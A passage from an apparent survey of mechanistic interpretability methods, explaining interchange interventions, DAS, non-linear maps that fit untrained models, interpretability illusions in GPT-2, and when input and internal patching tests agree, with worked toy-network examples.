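But D2 is 0 in both ordinary runs and 1 after the edit. To change B2 without changing B1, the experimenter has to write the new answer into D2, and C then copies it. The comparison is made only in the definition of B2, not in the circuit. The new variables even make D1 look useful. B1 is D1 renamed, but changing B1 while holding B2 fixed changes the output, because D2 has to change too.

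*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a simple model and a network under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Here B2 has no location of its own, because it is a relation between two gates.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such variables exist very widely. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. If experimenters may use any invertible map from internal states to variables, there is one under which the network passes every interchange intervention for that algorithm. The proof relies on five assumptions:

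- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
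- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about different internal states almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, if the weights are random and we ignore rounding. They accept that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but cite evidence that it holds for real language models.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Each input produces a different internal state, so the state identifies the input. The map can therefore work like a lookup table. For each state, it sets one coordinate to the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input. The spare coordinates keep the information needed for the algorithm's other steps.

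An interchange intervention then replaces the variable's value with one from another input. The resulting combination of values may not correspond to any real input, so it can be assigned an internal state from which the rest of the network produces the output that the algorithm requires. Such a state exists by the assumption about outputs, and because there are only countably many combinations, each can have its own state.

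So the map contains the algorithm's answers, much as the definition of B2 contained a comparison. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, because building the map requires perfect knowledge of the network and its states. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They used DAS with three kinds of map: one that kept the original units, a linear one, and a non-linear one made from an invertible neural network, which they could make more flexible by adding layers.

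The first experiments used small networks that had learned to compare two pairs almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. This drop might suggest that the network no longer stored the two comparisons separately. With a ten-layer non-linear map, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the conclusion about where the network stored the comparisons depended on the kind of map. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map gave an IIA of over 80%.

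The search failed for an algorithm whose only internal variable was a copy of the first object. IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was not flexible enough, since the network's states seemed to contain the object's identity.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. A typical prompt described two friends, Juana and Kristi, finding a mango at a bar, and ended with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word was "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then chose the other name.

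Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. IIA also reached 100% at every size for models with random weights, and the fully trained small models scored lower than their untrained versions.

The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map still gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including at the initial random weights. Linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

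These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model does not solve it, so the map must have supplied the ability to do so. During an interchange intervention, the map can convert the edited variables into whatever internal state makes the model print the right name. A perfect IIA is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the variable, or even that it can do the task.

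### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers had faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states. Suppose a program goes through states A, B and A, while a rock warming in the sun goes through physical states p1, p2 and p3. If we label p1 and p3 "A" and p2 "B", the rock has run the program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

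David Chalmers replied that a real implementation needs more structure. The program's state should have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between these parts should match those between the components. Labeling what the rock did doesn't establish what it would have done if one part had been different.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger argument of the same kind. The network has a separate variable for each component of the algorithm and responds correctly when someone changes those variables, so it appears to meet Chalmers's demands. But the theorem covers fewer systems, because it requires a network that solves the task and keeps a distinct record of every input. A rock does not solve the task, and it may not keep such a record.

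Another reply to Putnam, from *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), is that relabelling a wall's states does not make the wall give independent outputs in response to different inputs. This seems right about walls, but it does not help with a network that responds to its inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also consider a more positive view of the theorem. The proof describes how to control a network through familiar concepts such as "same shape", and interventionists want explanations that provide control. For a single, precisely defined behaviour, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more one could ask for. But the success of the untrained models suggests that someone who wants to know what a network uses also needs to know whether the network or the map computes the feature.

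A good restriction on maps would exclude the ones that succeeded on untrained models, but still allow methods to find information that a network really does store in a non-linear way. For example, one unit might store two digits, a and b, as the number 10a + b, which later layers separate.

### Allowing only linear maps

Linear maps exclude untrained networks fairly well, as the Pythia experiment shows. They also exclude the misleading definition of B2, because if the four possible pairs of values of D1 and D2 are the corners of a square, no straight line separates the corners where D1 and D2 are equal from those where they differ.

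Linear maps can still give misleading results. Earlier experiments found above-chance scores in random networks with very wide hidden layers, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, and finds such cases in experiments. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one task, they could make it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

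*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The linear maps into and out of the simple model may not enlarge any difference between states, so a map cannot succeed by amplifying a faint trace of a feature.

The main drawback of linear maps is that they miss some real codes. A linear map can copy the whole number 10a + b or none of it, so it cannot change one digit while keeping the other. The small recurrent networks that store a symbol in a state's direction and the symbol's position in the state's size pose a similar problem. Linear maps can handle some curved codes. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Because a circle lies in a plane, a linear map can capture it by copying everything in that plane.

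### Choosing the parts in advance

Another option is to use parts of the network already identified for independent reasons. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, using attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. They copied the outputs of chosen heads from one prompt to another and looked for the smallest set that usually transferred the answer.

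The results varied between models that performed almost equally well. Among ten models whose training differed only in the random seed, one (99% accuracy) carried the answer in a single head, while another (97%) needed five. If every network could match every hypothesis, such a test could not have distinguished them.

This approach should exclude untrained models because it has no learned map that could supply an ability the model lacks. It can still mislead when there is too little data. He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the true value was close to the threshold.

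Copying a whole component works whether or not the component encodes the variable linearly, but it also copies everything else in the component. For the unit that stores 10a + b, copying would show that the unit matters but would not separate the two digits. Copying a component also fails when a variable is spread across many parts, as in the trained networks that compared pairs.

### Limiting how complex the map can be

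One could instead allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map achieved a perfect score even when the model's weights were random, but maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. A limit of two layers would therefore have excluded the untrained model while still allowing some non-linear codes.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set such a limit. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, because a complex probe can learn the answers itself. They never agreed on how to balance accuracy against complexity. Still, an experimenter can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. If both are 100%, as they were with the eight-layer map, the search gives no evidence about what the network learned.

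### Judging a map by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues propose judging a map by whether it helps predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child does this by judging each pair separately, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should also be able to compare shapes with arrows. Failure would suggest that the original explanation was wrong or too broad.

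They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which internal variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether language models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

Prediction also tests Woodward's criterion of stability. The maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new examples similar to those used in training, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem. But when the test sentences contained only names absent from training, the IIA was low. A map that memorises which state goes with which name would fail in this way.

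Non-linear codes can pass this test. For example, a map that correctly separates the digits in 10a + b will also work on pairs of digits outside its training data. But a flexible map may fail on new inputs because it was trained on too few examples, even if the code is real. To interpret a failure, an experimenter needs to know that the same kind of map, trained on the same amount of data, can succeed on a network known to contain the variable.

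The prediction test also needs inputs that the map has not already covered. The two circuits for comparing pairs have only 16 possible inputs, and the misleading definition of B2 works for all of them. Tests with new kinds of objects, such as arrows, could distinguish the circuits. If a system has a separate gate for the second pair and that gate learns to compare arrows, the system should succeed whatever the first pair is. A system that computes the answer from all four objects at once could learn to compare arrows when the first pair matches but still fail when the first pair does not match.

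## When do tests on the input and tests inside the network give the same answer?

Moving the fruit changes a feature of the world, namely which side the fruit is on. Editing the robot's hidden unit h1 changes the value that later steps in the network use as the fruit's position. These are different variables, but they always match at an ordinary junction, so it is easy to treat them as one.

But h1 can fail to match the fruit's position. If someone moves the fruit inside a closed box, its position changes but h1 does not. If someone puts a convincing plastic pear on the right, h1 may become +1 although there is no fruit there. If an engineer sets h1 to +1 during a run, the fruit stays where it was, and the robot may drive away from it.

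In *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger and colleagues put variables from outside and inside the network into one causal model of restaurant reviews. The quality of the food affects the text of the review, the text affects the network's units, and the units affect the predicted rating. Behavioural interventions measure the effect of the whole chain, while internal interventions start partway along it. The definitions therefore don't guarantee that the two give the same answer, and if they do, that is a finding about the network.

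Unlike other internal edits, an interchange intervention uses a value that the source input produced. Suppose the source differs from the base only in the position of the boxed fruit. Then neither copying h1 nor moving the fruit changes what the robot does. An engineer who set h1 by hand would see the robot turn, and might wrongly expect moving the boxed fruit to have the same effect.

### The robot under both tests

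Let the fruit and the lamp both be on the right, so that the score is 2·1 + 1 = 3.

| Test | h1 | h2 | Score | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +1 | +1 | +3 | right |
| Move the fruit to the left | −1 | +1 | −1 | left |
| Copy h1 from a run with the fruit on the left | −1 | +1 | −1 | left |
| Move the lamp to the left | +1 | −1 | +1 | right |
| Copy h2 from a run with the lamp on the left | +1 | −1 | +1 | right |

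Moving the fruit and copying h1 both lower the score from 3 to −1 and reverse the turn. The tests also agree about the lamp, which changes the score by 2 and leaves the turn alone. In general, we can expect such agreement under five conditions:

1. The base and source inputs differ only in the feature.
2. All of the feature's influence on the decision passes through the edited part of the state.
3. The network could reach the inserted value in that context, that is, together with the rest of the state.
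4. The edit carries no other feature.
5. Both tests use the same effect variable.

### Choosing the two inputs

The first condition corresponds, inside the network, to a clean edit of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends using two inputs that differ in the relevant information but are otherwise as similar as possible.

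*PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a state from the first run to the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the state carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. But the landmarks differ in city, country, age and shape, so the result does not show which of these properties the state carries.

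The choice of source can also determine which feature an experiment tests. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses some sources that change the symbol of the correct option and others that change its content. An experimenter could copy the same part of the state from both kinds of source and test a different feature each time.

### Influence that goes around the edit

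We can state the second condition exactly. Let Y be the output as a number, such as the robot's score, and define

T = Y(source) − Y(base),

G = Y(base after the copy) − Y(base),

D = Y(source) − Y(base after the copy).

T is the total effect of changing the input, and G is the effect of the internal edit. D is the effect that the edit leaves out. Geiger and colleagues call it the direct effect because it bypasses the edited part. Adding the last two lines gives T = G + D, so the two tests agree exactly when D is zero.

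To look for influence that bypasses the edited part, an experimenter can leave that part alone and copy everything else. Arad and colleagues describe a version of this check in their benchmark's other competition, which asked for the set of components responsible for a behaviour. A proposed set does well if replacing the components outside it with their values from the other input barely changes the model's predictions. The robot passes such a check for the fruit. If only the fruit moves, h2 is the same in both runs, and copying it has no effect. (A second copy of the feature elsewhere in a network can complicate both the check and the original test.)

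### Unreachable states and stray features

A state can be an unusual combination of values even if each value is ordinary. Suppose a different robot stores the fruit's position in two units and stops if they disagree. Copying one unit's value from a run with the fruit on the other side makes the robot stop, although no position of the fruit would make it stop. This is why the third condition mentions the context.

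The fourth condition is needed even when the inputs differ only in the fruit's position, because copying along a direction can still change the lamp's unit, although copying whole units can't. For example, if the fruit and the lamp are both on the left in the base, its state is (−1, −1). If only the fruit is on the right in the source, its state is (+1, −1). The states differ by (2, 0). Copying along the direction (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) to the base, so the new state is (0, 0) and the score is 0. The lamp's unit has moved from −1 to 0 although the lamp is on the left in both inputs. The edit raises the score by 3, whereas moving the fruit raises it by 4.

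*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes that such edits should be complete, removing all trace of the targeted property, and selective, leaving other properties alone. The paper measures both with separately trained probes. In its experiments, linear edits were more reliable in later layers of a language model, and non-linear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers. The edit along (1, 1)/√2 is not selective, and a probe on h2 would show this.

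### Comparing like with like

The fifth condition is easy to break by accident, because people who study behaviour often record decisions and people who study internal states often record scores. Moving the lamp never reverses the robot's turn at a junction with fruit, but copying h2 changes the score by 2. Someone who compared these two results would wrongly report that the tests disagree.

Researchers often report the internal effect as a share of the effect of the input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the formula

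recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base),

where all three terms are values of the same score. Take a base with the fruit and the lamp on the left (−3) and a source with only the fruit on the right (+1). Copying h1 gives +1, so the recovery is 4/4, or 100%. If the lamp is on the right in the source too, the source's score is +3 and the recovery falls to 4/6, or 67%, even though the edit and its result are the same. The lower figure reflects the lamp, which the edit was never meant to move.

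The ratio is useless if the input has almost no effect, since the denominator is then close to zero. It is also an average over particular inputs and edits. Asiaee points out that a test that usually swaps a tenth of the variables and one that usually swaps half of them support different claims, even if both use the same score.

### A maze with one connection too many

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, report a case in which the two kinds of test disagreed. They trained small transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists every pair of connected neighbouring cells, then the start and the target, and the model has to write out the path. Two of the models, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

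Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find how the models represented these connections. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express an internal state as a combination of a few active components from a large set. One of the models, Terry, had one component for each connection. Switching on the component for a connection that the maze lacked could make Terry take a path through it.

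The same kind of edit worked on Stan in 35% of cases. But Stan failed when the researchers wrote the extra connection into the text instead, because this made the text too long. Each connection adds four tokens, the units of text a model processes, and Stan could not handle texts longer than those in its training. Terry, which encodes positions differently, did better with longer texts.

The first of the five conditions failed. The longer text changed both the maze and the length of the input, while the internal edit changed only the stand-in for the maze. The input test alone would have suggested that Stan could not use the extra connection, so the internal test was more informative here. But the internal test was imperfect too, because Spies and colleagues set the component to the highest value they had seen in a sample, at every point in the text where a connection ended, instead of copying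 its value from a source run. This may have caused some of the failures in the other 65% of cases.

### What a correct causal abstraction guarantees

If a simple causal model is a correct abstraction of the network, the two tests must agree for the interventions that the abstraction covers. Suppose the simple model has three variables in a chain, F → B → decision, where F is the fruit's position and B is its stand-in. The argument has four steps:

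1. Changing the network's input so that the fruit is on the left corresponds to setting F to "left" in the simple model.
2. Copying the stand-in from a run with the fruit on the left corresponds to setting B to "left".
3. In the simple model these two interventions lead to the same decision, because F affects the decision only through B.
4. A correct abstraction matches the network's output to the simple model's output after each intervention, so the network makes the same decision in both cases.

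The two tests give the same answer in an example from the network that compares two pairs. With the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), copying the last two first-layer units from a source whose second pair matched changed the answer to "alike". Changing the fourth input from 1 to 0 also makes the second pair match. The first layer is then 0, 0, 0, 0 and the output is 0, as they were after the copy.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues note that an abstraction of this type always covers changes to the input and interchange interventions. It does so because the translation into the simple model must give a meaning to every internal state that some input produces. Researchers can assign that meaning by giving each state the value that B has on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same state but require different values of B, the proposed abstraction is wrong.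 States that no input produces may have no meaning under the translation, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

The guarantee also covers only what the translation keeps. If the translation keeps the robot's turn and drops its score, the two tests must give the same turn but may give different scores.

An abstraction has to cover changes to the input, so an algorithm that solves a task can't be an abstraction of a network that can't do the task. Flexible maps achieved an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models, but the models' ordinary answers are wrong. The proposed algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of them, even though the edited runs follow it. Running the behavioural test as well would reveal this.

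### Copying a whole layer

At some places in a network, we can tell that the two kinds of test agree without using an abstraction or running an experiment. A language model has a separate state for each token at every layer, and in the usual design each layer computes its states from those of the layer before. The last layer's state at the final token determines the probabilities of the next word.

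Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a place in the network a cut if the output depends on the input only through the states there. The output may also depend on things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights. They single out two kinds of complete cut. One is every position of one layer, if the base and the source have the same length and their tokens line up. The other is the last layer's state at the final token, which they call the readout.

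The paper proves that whole-state patching at a complete cut has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, or G = T. The part of the network after the cut computes the output from the states at the cut and from things that are the same in both runs. Patching replaces those states with the source's, so this part performs the same arithmetic as in the source run and gives the same output. In the robot, h1 and h2 together form a complete cut, which is why copying both reproduced the source's score.

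An experimenter cannot copy a whole layer position by position between prompts of different lengths, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", but copying the readout still works. The result covers only the next word. If the model goes on to write a paragraph, its later words can depend on states of the base prompt that the copy did not replace.

Agreement between the two tests at a complete cut does not show where the network processes the feature. The tests agree at the first layer, where the network may have done little more than encode the words, and at the last, where the answer is nearly ready. They also agree in a network with random weights, and for a feature that the network does not use, since both effects are then zero. If copying a whole layer changes the answer, this is not evidence that this layer in particular represents the feature, because copying any other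 whole layer would change the answer too.

Such a copy is still useful for checking an experiment's code, because any difference between G and T at a complete cut must come from a mistake or from rounding. It is also a baseline for edits trained to change the output, which sometimes have a larger effect than copying the whole state.

### Copying part of a layer

Most experiments copy less than a complete cut. Patching can replace anything from a whole layer to a single attention head or neuron (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). Tanyel and Ayvaz call a place a partial cut if it is only part of a layer and the output also depends on the rest of that layer. A single token's position is the usual example. G need not equal T at a partial cut, so agreement between them is evidence about where the feature's influence passes.

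In one example, the model Qwen2.5-0.5B has to sum up a short movie review as "great" or "terrible". The positive and negative versions differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, copying the state at either word moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because later layers still received the other word's state from the base input. By layer 10, copying the state at the verb produced only 9% of the total effect. Copying the whole layer would still have produced all of it, so nearly all of the influence was passing through other positions. Neither partial result matches the behavioural test, but together they show how the route of the influence changes from layer to layer, which the behavioural test cannot show.

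The route can also differ between models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's reasoning, by copying states between runs with and without the suggestion. This moved the output towards that of the other run, which is consistent with the copied states carrying some of the suggestion's influence. Copying the states at filler words in the response had the larger effect in Gemma-4-E4B-it, while copying those at the question had the larger effect in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A behavioural test could have shown that both models respond to the suggestion, but not this difference.

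When a partial copy changes nothing, it follows only that copying this state, in this context, makes no difference to this output. *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the state may contain the information even if later layers don't read it from there, as with the robot's lamp when the effect variable is the turn.

Copying part of a layer can also have a larger effect than the change in the input that the copy came from. In Pythia-410m, on the same kind of movie review, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at the adjective and the verb and measured 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The copying involved no training. Since T = G + D, the direct effect must have been about −20% of the total, so copying the remaining positions from the source as well would have partly reversed the change in the answer. The partial copy had this larger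 effect in only one of the seven models they tested.

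## What does it show when an internal edit changes the decision more than the input does?

The partial copy in Pythia-410m had a larger effect than the input, although nobody had trained it. The directions that DAS learns often have effects that exceed the input's by much more. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how an edit can have a large effect without being strong evidence that the network represents the feature there.

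### A direction made from two idle units

The network takes a number x and outputs the same number. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x) and its output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3. The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also stores x, but its output weight is zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second unit dormant because it is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output.

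The base input is x = 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and the source input is x = 5, which gives the state (5, 0, 5). We copy from the source to the base along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two idle units.

1. The source state differs from the base state by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the base state gives (3, 2, 1).
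4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source.

| What we copy | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The edit works because a copy uses its direction twice, once to measure how the two states differ and once to change the base state. Here the measurement comes entirely from unit 1, which stores x, but half of the change goes into unit 2, which affects the output.

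This network does use x, so the edit misleads only about the route. The same kind of edit can also make an unused feature look used. Suppose a robot computes the score 2·h1 + 4·h3, where h1 is the fruit's position, h2 is the lamp's position and h3 is always 0. Moving the lamp never changes the score. With the fruit and the lamp on the left, the state is (−1, −1, 0) and the score is −2. If we replace the state's component along (0, 1, 1)/√2 with its value from a run where the fruit is on the left and the lamp is on the right, the state becomes (−1, 0, 1), the score becomes +2, and the robot turns right. An engineer who saw only this edit would conclude that the robot follows the lamp.

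### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. To name the right person, the model uses information about whether the giver was named first or second. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass this information along the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each token's state separately, seemed to contribute little.

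They trained DAS to find one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They measured the effect of each edit as the percentage by which it reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average.

| Place | Copying everything there | DAS direction | DAS direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
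| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but copying only one direction within it nearly halved that preference. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cancel eliminated most of this effect. The effect of the residual-stream direction barely depended on such a part, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as a largely faithful description of how the model tracks the names.

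They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP. A direction in a random layer can't be something the layer learned. An MLP of this size can contain many such directions because it has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, which means its output weights cancel at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions.

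### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think the three-unit network can be described in two equally correct ways.

To see why, let u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 − h2, as we did for the robot. Both equal x on every input, and the network's output is u − v + h3, or x − x + x. In this description, the effects of u and v on the output normally cancel. The edit changes u to x′ but leaves v alone, so the output becomes x′ − x + x = x′. In Woodward's terms, changing u while holding v fixed changes the output, although the input has no net effect through u and v together.

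Makelov and colleagues accept that their small network can be described this way. For GPT-2, they argue that exact cancellation is the less likely explanation. Their theory predicts a similar direction in every MLP between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel. The result with random weights supports their argument, because training cannot have put a cancelling pair there.

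Wu and colleagues also object that the check in the last column of the table can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) is obviously right, since it is just the third unit. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that copying with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the check.

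This figure assumes that (0, 0.4, 0.2) keeps its length of about 0.45. If we first scale it to length 1, as is normal before copying, the output is 5 and the direction passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because its remaining part points the same way. Without scaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2.6, so the check rejects both directions. Either way, the check cannot distinguish the two in a network with a single output, although an MLP with 768 outputs provides more information.

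Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, DAS changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that a percentage reduction in log odds can look large when the probability has barely changed. For example, an edit that lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the log odds by about 50%.

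That example is less worrying for GPT-2, which starts out preferring the correct name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the score by 46.7% lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1. The edit changes the score considerably but has little effect on which name the model chooses, so the dispute is partly about which effect variable to use. Makelov and colleagues prefer the score because several components often contribute to one answer, and three effects of this size would together reverse the answer.

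The two groups also disagree about an experiment on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to replace one particular answer with another. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction need not represent anything about landmarks or cities, and would probably fail on other facts.

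### States that no input produces

The edited state (3, 2, 1) is unnatural because every input gives the second unit the value 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that edits often produce such states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that at least one copy of this kind gives a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. It also reports unnatural states in tests of three common methods, including a version of DAS.

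An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if the change is in a direction that has no effect on later layers. For example, setting the first of the three units to 100 would produce a state that no ordinary input produces, but it wouldn't change the output.

The paper gives a small network in which the departure does matter. Each state has four numbers, which feed three hidden units. The network outputs A if the units add up to more than zero and B otherwise. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

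| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds both times, so someone who counted successes would score both edits as correct. For the first B, however, it works only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. For the second B, it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A.

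An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In the paper's example, the network also receives a context signal and can give a third answer, C. When the signal is low, the edited state gives A, as intended. When the signal is somewhat higher, the edited state gives C, even though a signal of that strength would not produce C without the edit. An experimenter would have to test many contexts to notice this.

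One remedy is to penalise unnatural states while training DAS. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. But even a small departure from natural states can activate a dormant pathway, and the paper offers no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

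Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how copying one direction can change the output more than copying the entire state. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w contain the rate at which the score rises with each unit. To first order, meaning that we treat the score as a linear function of the state, copying along a direction d of length 1 changes the score by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

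If we add up these effects over a complete set of perpendicular directions, we get w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. Copying one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

For our original robot, whose score is 2·h1 + h2, the formula is exact and w is (2, 1). Suppose the source differs from the base only because the fruit has moved from left to right, so Δ is (2, 0). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ.

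| What we copy | Change in (h1, h2) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (2, 0) | +4 |
| The direction (0.97, 0.23) | (1.89, 0.45) | +4.24 |
| The perpendicular direction | (0.11, −0.45) | −0.24 |

The first direction has a larger effect because it also moves the lamp's unit partway to the right, although the lamp is in the same place in both runs. The perpendicular direction moves that unit back. The larger effect therefore suggests that the edit has changed something besides the fruit's position. Copying h1 alone gives exactly 4.

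The largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. As a multiple of the effect of copying the whole state, it is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

For the robot, θ is about 27° and the maximum is 1.06. For the three-unit network, θ is about 72° and the maximum is 2.08, so a well-chosen direction could move the output from 1 to about 9.3, while the source gives only 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, and the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 for that angle.

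DAS came close to this when tested at the readout, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, editing along the DAS direction had 2.98 times the effect of replacing the input. Across fourteen models, the models' medians ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect.

DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises, even beyond the probability that the model gives when it reads the source. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the training from the same starting directions but penalised the squared difference between the edit's effect and the input's effect. Edits along the resulting directions typically had effects within about 3% of the input's. Since the network, the data and the starting points were the same, the training objective must have caused most of the excess.

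Earlier in the network, the gap can be much larger. Copying the whole state at the review's verb in layer 10 produced only 9% of the input's effect, but copying a DAS direction at the same place produced 86%. The DAS direction did this mainly by making the last word attend more to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their values from the base run, the effect fell to 9%. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output, usually only slightly, while whole-state patching had no clear positive effect.

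They recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching beside every learned effect. This comparison would expose the edit that made a robot seem to follow the lamp, since copying that robot's whole state leaves the score at −2. But the comparison only measures the size of an effect, and doesn't show which route the effect takes through the network. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would not reveal it. And the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole state (123.6%).

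### Planting dormant pathways on purpose

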